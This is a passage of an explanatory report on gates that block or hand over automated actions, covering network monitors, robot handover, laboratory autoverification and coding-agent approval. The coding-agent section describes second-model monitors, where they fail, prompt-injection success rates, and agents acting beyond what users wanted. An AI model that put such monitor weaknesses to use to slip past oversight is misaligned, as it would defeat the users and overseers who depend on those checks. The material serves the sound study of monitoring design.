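People may also misjudge when an agent needs help. duo-ai's *Skyline*, a documentation page, warns that agents may not perceive the world as people do, so what is hard for one may be easy for the other. It therefore recommends using a trained gate rather than human judgement to estimate the best possible result. *Give Me an Example Like This* (2024) found such a mismatch in a navigation task. Half of the 18 participants tried to spread their demonstrations evenly over the starting positions, but the agent needed help in quite different places.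 As a result, they used up their limited number of demonstrations on similar cases.

Simulated experts leave out much of what makes handover difficult, because they respond at once, never tire, and are no harder to call on at 3 a.m. than at noon. Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that their experts lack the variability and biases of human operators. People also change with practice. In *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* (2023), participants who shared control of a robot finished the main task faster on their fifth trial than on their first, but they did not have fewer collisions, and an expert operator was still significantly better. A penalty for asking for help that is based on an operator's first week may therefore be too high a month later. It could also become too low, because a good gate rarely calls the operator, who then gets little practice.

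### Monitors inside the network

Another kind of gate checks the values of a network's internal units, each of which computes one number from the input. Two early designs differ from each other in the same way that count rules differ from magnitude rules.

The monitor in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) records only whether each unit in one layer is on (above zero) or off. For each class, it stores every on/off pattern that occurred on correctly classified training images. A new image passes if its pattern differs in at most γ units from at least one stored pattern for the predicted class. This is a count rule, but it counts differences from the nearest stored pattern instead of departures from a range.

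The network with 40 units misclassified 1.19% of the handwritten digits in the validation set. The next table shows the published percentages as numbers of images out of 10,000.

| Tolerance γ | Images blocked | Errors caught (of 119) | Correct images blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 (69%) | 684 (6.9%) |
| 1 | 201 | 44 (37%) | 157 (1.6%) |
| 2 | 60 | 19 (16%) | 41 (0.4%) |

Cheng and colleagues favour γ = 2, because at that setting the monitor gives no warning on 99.4% of images and nearly a third of its warnings are correct. But it misses 84% of errors. If an error is much worse than an extra review, γ = 0 is the better choice.

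On traffic signs, where 21 units were monitored for the stop sign only, a higher tolerance did less harm. The percentages fit a sample of 240 images. With γ = 0 the monitor would have blocked 79 of them, including 8 errors, and with γ = 3 it would have blocked 11, including 6 errors. The higher setting reduces false blocks from 71 to 5 but misses two more errors, although such small numbers could easily come out differently in another sample.

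The monitor in *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) keeps the actual values of the network's units. It sorts each class's correctly classified training images into clusters and records the smallest and largest value of every unit in each cluster. These ranges give each class several small boxes instead of one large box with empty corners. The monitor blocks an image whose values lie outside every box for the predicted class. Guérin and colleagues later tested this method against classification errors.

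The designer sets the tolerance by enlarging each box around its centre by some percentage, so that values just outside the old edge pass. Enlarging a box by 9% moves each edge outwards by 4.5% of the box's width, so the monitor becomes a magnitude rule that blocks when the largest excess, as a fraction of box width, is above 0.045. In a test with five familiar digits and five unfamiliar ones, 9% was just enough to remove all false alarms. *Prioritizing Corners in OoD Detectors via Symbolic String Manipulation* (2022) allows a separate margin for each unit, which is useful if some units vary more than others.

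The number of training cases matters as much for these boxes as for sensor ranges. Henzinger and colleagues trained their traffic-sign network on fewer than 1,000 images per class, and its last hidden layer had 84 units. By the 2/(n + 1) formula, a single box per class would block up to about 15% of ordinary images, and smaller boxes would block more. They enlarged the boxes by 10% for this dataset.

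A designer might combine the two approaches by recording several levels per unit instead of on and off. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023), an overview, points out that the number of differing bits then loses its physical meaning. Suppose two bits encode four levels as 00, 01, 10 and 11. A rise from the second level to the third changes both bits, while a larger rise from the first to the third changes only one, so the gate would treat the smaller rise as the bigger deviation.

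### Robots that stop or call an operator

*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robotic manipulation, describes handing control to a person as the most reliable response when it is no longer justified for a robot to continue alone, but also the one that preserves the least autonomy. An unnecessary stop wastes an operator's time and may interrupt a movement halfway.

In *AutoIntervene*, Tang and Zhi (2026) tested handover on a real two-armed robot that learned each task from 30 demonstrations. Five times a second, the gate compares the current camera images and the robot's next planned movements with stored moments from training. It rejects the plan if the images match too poorly, or if the planned movements differ too much from those recorded at similar-looking moments. After two rejections in a row, the operator takes over. Like the agent that asks a mentor, this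 gate requires a familiar action as well as a familiar state.

In the controlled test, the robot had to open the lid of a box. Tang and Zhi moved the box by 5 cm in ten runs, which made the robot miss its grasp, and changed nothing in ten others. They also ran the gate with one of its two checks removed, and adapted two earlier gates to the same robot. RND-DAgger measures how novel the situation is, and LazyDAgger estimates how far the robot's action is from what an expert would do.

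| Gate | Failures handed over in time | Undisturbed runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| AutoIntervene | 100% | 0 of 10 |
| AutoIntervene, image check only | 90% | 0 of 10 |
| AutoIntervene, movement check only | 0% | 0 of 10 |
| RND-DAgger | 80% | 9 of 10 |
| LazyDAgger | 40% | 8 of 10 |

The novelty gate stopped nine of ten runs that needed no help. Novelty can't be the whole problem, because the image check also measures unfamiliarity, and on its own it caught 90% of failures with no false stops. The thresholds were also set differently. RND-DAgger's was twice the average training score, as in its original recipe, while Tang and Zhi set theirs from the scores of six held-out demonstrations. With only ten runs, zero false stops is compatible with a true false-stop rate of up to 26%.

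The image check worked because the moved box was visible. When Tang and Zhi instead lowered an object so that it looked almost the same, the robot kept grasping at nothing. The full gate still handed over control every time because it also tracks how far the task should have advanced and rejects the plan when the stored examples run out. Without that tracking, the gate handed over control only 30% of the time.

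Returning control to the robot needs its own threshold. RND-DAgger uses the same threshold for taking control from the robot and for returning it, so a small rise in the score just after the robot resumes can send control straight back to the operator. AutoIntervene applies stricter thresholds for returning control than for taking it. A waterworks would have the same problem if its water temperature hovered around the edge of the model's training range, and it could use the same remedy.

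Tang and Zhi retrained the robot twice on the operators' corrections, and its average success rate without help over seven tasks rose from 31% to 80%. When the operators decided for themselves when to take control and hand it back, the success rate reached 69%, and they spent more time in control (180 seconds per task instead of 123). Tang and Zhi think the operators often handed control back too late and so recorded movements the robot could already make.

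### Comparing what happened with what should have happened

*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector on a larger set of 320 failed and 80 successful runs of surgical tasks, such as picking up a needle or pulling back tissue. Two of the four tasks were simulated, and two used a real surgical robot with synthetic tissue. The detector learns from successful demonstrations how the camera image normally changes after a given series of commands, and it raises an alarm when the actual image doesn't fit.

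With a camera on the robot's wrist, the detector caught 95.6% of the failures and raised a false alarm in 2 of the 80 successful runs. With a fixed camera, it caught only 46%. A score that checked whether the wrist image was unusual caught 62%, with the same number of false alarms. The 95.6% figure is probably somewhat optimistic for real use, because Huang and colleagues deliberately induced 230 of the failures. The detector caught 98.7% of those and 87.8% of the 90 that occurred naturally. They ran it on recordings, so it never stopped a robot. In a replay, the alarm came on average about a second after the failure began.

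The frozen camera is the most useful case for a waterworks. In ten runs the camera kept repeating an old image, like a pressure sensor stuck at 4 bar. Each frame looked normal, and the score for unusual images caught only one of the ten failures. The full detector caught nine, because the picture didn't change when the commands should have changed it. A version without access to the commands caught only two. A gate at the waterworks could likewise check whether the pressure responds when the pump speeds up.

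Some deviations, such as a changed background, are harmless and do not require a stop. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) adds a second stage, in which a model that interprets images examines each alarm and discards the harmless ones. This can reduce false blocks, but the second model can also dismiss a real failure, and it cannot detect one that the first stage missed.

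### Many checks in one task

A false-block rate that sounds low for a single decision can make a long task almost impossible to finish without interruption. If a gate wrongly blocks a share q of ordinary steps, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false block in T checks is

1 − (1 − q)^T

A robot that runs five checks a second makes 300 in a minute, and a waterworks that receives one suggestion a minute receives 1,440 a day.

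| False blocks per check | 10 checks | 300 checks | 1,440 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 26% | 76% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 3.0% | 13% |

Because false blocks tend to cluster, the true figures are usually lower. They can never exceed q × T, however the steps are related.

If each check has a 1% chance of a false rejection and rejections are independent, requiring two rejections in a row, as AutoIntervene does, cuts the chance of a false stop in 300 checks from 95% to 3%. But if glare on the camera lasts for several checks, one rejection makes the next more likely. If half of all rejections are followed by another, the chance of a false stop is still about 53%. The rule also lets the first rejected action run, which means a fifth of a second of movement for a robot arm but a minute at the wrong pump setting for the waterworks.

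Huang and colleagues applied the conformal method to whole runs rather than single cases. They recorded the highest score in each of 19 successful runs and used the largest of these as the threshold. On average, at most 5% of successful runs then trigger any alarm, however strongly the steps within a run depend on each other. The waterworks could treat each day as a run and use 19 trouble-free days, although a threshold based only on days in January would be unreliable in July.

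Raising the limit to reduce false alarms over a whole run makes each check less sensitive. Suppose the score is normally distributed and a failure raises it by 3 standard deviations. A limit that blocks 1% of ordinary steps has a 75% chance of catching the failure at any one check. Keeping false alarms to 5% of runs with 300 independent checks requires a higher limit, which reduces that chance to 28%. If the failure lasts for ten checks and the random variation in the score is independent between them, the higher limit has a 96% chance of catching it at least once.

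Those later chances don't help if the first wrong action can't be undone. A designer can avoid much of the problem by applying the lower limit only to irreversible steps. If 5 of the 300 steps are irreversible and each has a 1% chance of being falsely blocked, false blocks on those steps will interrupt about 5% of runs.

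## Gates in working systems

Few gates in daily use compare an input with a model's training data. Some scientific software does this by applying a strict range rule before it gives a prediction. Hospital laboratories use similar rules to release results to doctors, but base the limits on patients' results instead of a model's training cases. Coding agents gate actions by their type and by a second model's assessment of them.

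### Range gates on predictions

ArcGIS Pro, Esri's mapping software, can predict where a species lives from variables such as rainfall and altitude. Esri's help page for warning *110422* says that the software withholds the prediction for a location if any continuous variable is outside its training range, unless the user has allowed extrapolation. This is a count rule with k = 0, and the safe default is to leave the location blank on the map.

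Esri's manual page *Presence-only Prediction (MaxEnt) (Spatial Statistics)* lists extrapolation as allowed by default. Unless the user changes that setting, the software predicts for every location and shows a warning, described in Esri's *110423*, with the number of locations where it extrapolated. A waterworks that copied this default would count out-of-range actions without stopping them from running automatically.

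A tool for brain-imaging research has its range gate enabled. Researchers who pool many brain-scan studies need a significance threshold to separate real agreement between studies from chance. The standard method simulates thousands of random datasets, which can take hours. In *Predictive modeling of significance thresholding in activation likelihood estimation meta-analysis*, Frahm, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained models on 68,100 simulated datasets to predict the threshold instantly. The inputs describe the number of experiments, their sample sizes and how many foci (points of brain activity) each reported. The software uses the prediction only if the dataset has 10 to 150 experiments and no experiment has more than 300 subjects or 150 foci. Otherwise it shows a warning and runs the simulation.

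Frahm and colleagues tested the models on 21 real datasets, some of which overlapped. One dataset was outside the limits because two of its experiments had 634 and 175 foci. It had by far the largest prediction error for two of the three kinds of threshold, but the prediction for the third was very good, so a block there would have been false. If the training experiments had between 1 and 150 foci, the two excesses are 3.2 and 0.17. A magnitude rule with a limit of 0.5 would also have blocked this dataset, but it would have passed a dataset whose only unusual experiment had 175 foci.

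A strict rule makes sense here because the fallback gives a reliable answer and its only drawback is the extra computing time. The software still compares the simulated threshold with the blocked prediction every 1,000 rounds, and can stop early if they agree.

### Automatic release of laboratory results

Hospital laboratories use a gate called autoverification. After an analyser measures a blood sample, software either sends the result to the doctor or holds it for a specialist. Because the result is a measurement rather than a model's suggestion, the gate checks whether it is plausible.

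*The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* (Çinpolat, 2026) describes such a system at a 535-bed hospital in Çanakkale, Türkiye, whose laboratory runs about 270,000 tests a month. The software holds a result that breaks any of several rules and shows the specialist which one. For most tests, the range rule uses the normal reference interval, widened by the allowable measurement error. Other rules check for a large change since the patient's last result, contradictions between related results, and alarms from the analyser.

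The system released 71.1% of results automatically, but only 21% of tubes. One tube usually provides several results, and presumably a tube counts as released only if all of its results are. If results were independent, four or five per tube would be enough to cause this drop, as with a k = 0 rule on many features. Release rates for individual tests ranged from 97.7% for LDL cholesterol to 23.5% for a marker of heart failure. Many hospital patients are ill, so limits based on healthy people cause many correct results to be held. The median result arrived only 6 minutes sooner for emergency tests and 12 minutes sooner for routine ones.

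Some of the rules check combinations of results. The software flags a direct bilirubin result higher than the total bilirubin, which is impossible because the total includes direct bilirubin. It also flags high potassium together with low calcium, a sign that an additive from another tube has contaminated the sample. Specialists can explain these rules more easily than a Mahalanobis distance, but the rules catch only combinations that somebody anticipated.

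A hospital in Beijing set its limits from data, so its gate is closer to a count rule with quantile ranges. *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes ranges for five thyroid tests, each set to cover 99% of past patients' results. The software also holds results that have changed too much within 60 days and ten implausible combinations of results. Over three months, 43,224 of 57,488 specimens passed (75.2%). Pass rates for the individual tests were between 83% and 91%. If the tests were independent, only 56% of specimens with all five would pass. The actual rate was higher partly because some specimens had fewer tests, and partly because abnormal thyroid results tend to occur together, which concentrates the failures in fewer specimens.

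The ranges held far more specimens than their 99% coverage implies. If 1% of results fall outside the range for each test, at most 5% of specimens can have a result out of range. Even after Gao and colleagues loosened some limits, the gate held 22.2% of specimens. The ranges accounted for 70% of those, or 15.5% of all specimens. The newer patients may have been sicker than the earlier ones, or the ranges may have been narrower than intended. A designer should measure the share of specimens held on current data instead of inferring it from the ranges' nominal coverage.

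A specialist can check a held result directly, as with a blocked scan. In a five-day trial in Beijing, senior technologists found no errors in 151 released results and no false blocks in a sample of about 137 held results. The first finding puts the error rate among released results below about 2% with 95% confidence. In routine use, however, they judged that 36 of 381 held specimens (9.4%) had failed only because the ranges were too strict. At that rate, a sample of 137 would almost certainly have included some false blocks, so the two audits probably used different standards. Loosening the ranges raised the pass rate from 75.2% to 77.8%.

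The rule about changes can't be applied to new patients because they have no earlier results. The gate can apply only the other rules, even though the laboratory knows least about these patients.

Similar pass rates can come from different rules. *Establishment and application of autoverification system for HbA1c testing* describes a system that automatically verifies results from a test of long-term blood sugar. The most permissive of its four versions passed 83.7% of samples. Range limits held 0.87% of results, while logical rules held 14.15%.

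### Coding agents: the kind of action and a second model

Coding agents are programs that use language models to write software and run commands on a user's computer. Novelty would be a poor basis for gating these commands, because some of the most destructive ones, such as the one that overwrites a shared project's history, are familiar. The gates in use are therefore designed to assess how much damage a command could do and whether it is permitted.

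OpenAI's agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read files, edit a project folder and run local commands. Actions that stay inside the sandbox run automatically. Codex must ask for approval to do anything outside it, such as use the network. Since April 2026, users have been able to let a second agent answer these requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the second agent, which denied 7. Codex found a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Under manual approval, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests.

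A denial comes with a reason and an instruction not to pursue the same result by another route. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the software also interrupts the agent after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the second agent reviews it again and may still refuse.

The snapshot shows how much less often the gate interrupts people, but it provides no evidence of safety. A 99% approval rate could mean that nearly all requests were harmless or that the second agent approved too much. In OpenAI's separate tests on synthetic cases, the second agent denied 90.3% of actions that went beyond what the user wanted and 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in content that the agent reads). The 99.3% figure covers three types of attack and falls to 90.2% when all types are included,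 although Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the additional misses minor. They warn that testers managed to mislead the second agent and that harmful actions inside the sandbox never reach it.

Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, has a similar gate called auto mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that read-only tools and edits inside the project folder run without further checks. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a language model classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision. A quick filter first blocks anything doubtful, and a slower stage then re-examines only the blocked actions.

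| Stage | Ordinary actions blocked (of 10,000) | Real unauthorised actions missed (of 52) | Synthetic data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false blocks but lets more of the dangerous actions through. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could be between about 8% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

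A false-block rate of 0.4% gives a 70% chance of at least one false block in 300 independent actions. This is tolerable because a blocked agent usually only has to try another route. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, control returns to the user.

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode was now the default in Claude Code for individual and team plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). By November 12, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, with exceptions such as the configuration for US health data.

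The announcement includes a prompt-injection test that Anthropic commissioned from an outside company. None of 720 attacks succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded without it, so these results show little about what the gate adds. The effect of a gate is clearer for an OpenAI model, against which 19.03% of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. A second-model gate can thus stop many attacks that the first model does not resist, though this comparison comes from a competitor of OpenAI and covers one version of the software.

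Agents that manage computer networks and cloud services change systems that other people depend on, as an agent running a waterworks would. The survey *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) found fairly strong evidence for agents that read data and diagnose faults, but much less for agents that change configurations or run without supervision. The gates it describes include policy checks, human approval, trials on a small part of the system, and automatic rollback. Rollback can't undo some physical effects, such as the loss of water from a drained reservoir.

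### How well people review

When a gate sends actions to a person for approval, the benefit depends on whether that person stops the harmful ones. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval.

To measure attention directly, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command, which the software would not have run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

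Testers refused 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so requiring approval from both a human and the classifier would have raised the number caught only from 937 to 943.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so developers protecting their own data may be more careful. Anthropic also chose the test of its own product. The experiment measured only misses; the separate test on ordinary actions found few false blocks, but it used an earlier version.

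Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, and a model graded the harm. If the safety system flagged harmless sessions more readily in auto mode, the auto-mode percentage would be lower even if both modes were equally safe. The figures also don't measure the rate of harm across all sessions.

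Independent research supports the general finding that ordinary approval requests work badly. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of which violated the user's instructions. Many violations were visible only from earlier steps, as when an agent sends an approved recipient a file that contains forbidden data. Each volunteer saw one of four displays.

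| What the request showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Details, instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The difference between the last two displays could be due to chance. Even with the short description, volunteers stopped 45% of harmful requests, far more than Anthropic's testers did. One likely reason is that half of the requests were harmful, so the volunteers had more reason to stay alert than someone who sees one dangerous command among dozens of routine ones. A waterworks could likewise tell operators that a setting will empty a reservoir by 6 a.m., instead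 of asking them to approve a pump speed of 70%.

Scrutiny may also decline over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments per review fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of their reviews. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues can't rule out that the agents' code improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals.

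Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The share was still 61% among those who carefully checked most or all of the agent's code. It was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, and 43% among those who did not. These are self-reports from a sample that does not represent all developers, but they give little reason to expect that warnings alone would improve review.

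Frequent approval requests also lead people to switch the gate off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, according to Anthropic's figures from before auto mode became the default. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that weak user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents. In 80 of those 105, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request did not make the command's effect clear.

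Past approvals are a poor guide to what a gate should allow. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to finish rather than growing trust. A waterworks that loosened its threshold because operators had approved the last 500 blocked actions might only be adapting the gate to their fatigue.

### What weak review does to a gate

In the worked example, the waterworks gate blocked 1,500 of 10,000 suggestions, including 250 of the 400 harmful ones. The example assumed that reviewers catch every harmful suggestion the gate blocks. The next table keeps the costs of 100 per harmful action and 2 per review, but uses catch rates from the two experiments on approval requests.

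| Share of blocked harmful actions that reviewers stop | Harmful actions that run | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (original assumption) | 150 | 18,000 |
| 76% (best display) | 210 | 24,000 |
| 45% (short description) | 288 | 31,750 |
| 13.6% (Anthropic's testers) | 366 | 39,600 |
| 5% (the same testers after 50 requests) | 388 | 41,750 |
| No gate | 400 | 40,000 |

The reviews cost 3,000 in total, so the gate breaks even only if reviewers stop at least 30 of the 250 harmful actions, or 12%. Operators may well judge pump settings better than testers judge commands, but a waterworks should measure this before relying on it. It could do so as Anthropic did, by occasionally showing operators a harmful setting that the software will never carry out.

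A stricter threshold can let more harmful actions through. Suppose the waterworks doubles the number of reviews to 3,000, and the gate holds 320 harmful actions for review instead of 250. If the extra work lowers the operators' catch rate from 17% to 5%, they will stop 16 harmful actions instead of about 43.

A safe default avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on anyone's attention. The brain-imaging tool runs its simulation whether or not the user reads the warning, and a coding agent can look for a safer route without asking anyone. The waterworks could keep the current pump setting, or switch to a conventional controller, until an operator chooses something else. This works only if the default is safe in the conditions that triggered the block. If a water main bursts, for example, the current pump setting may keep feeding the leak.

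Sending fewer cases to people should help them pay attention, but it also gives them less practice. Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, propose alerts for patients who differ substantially from a model's training population, which would be an OOD gate for diagnosis. They also warn that automating routine cases leaves doctors with only the hardest ones and erodes the skill needed to handle them. They argue for this effect but don't measure it. Even so, a waterworks could guard against the risk by having operators set the pumps themselves on some ordinary days.
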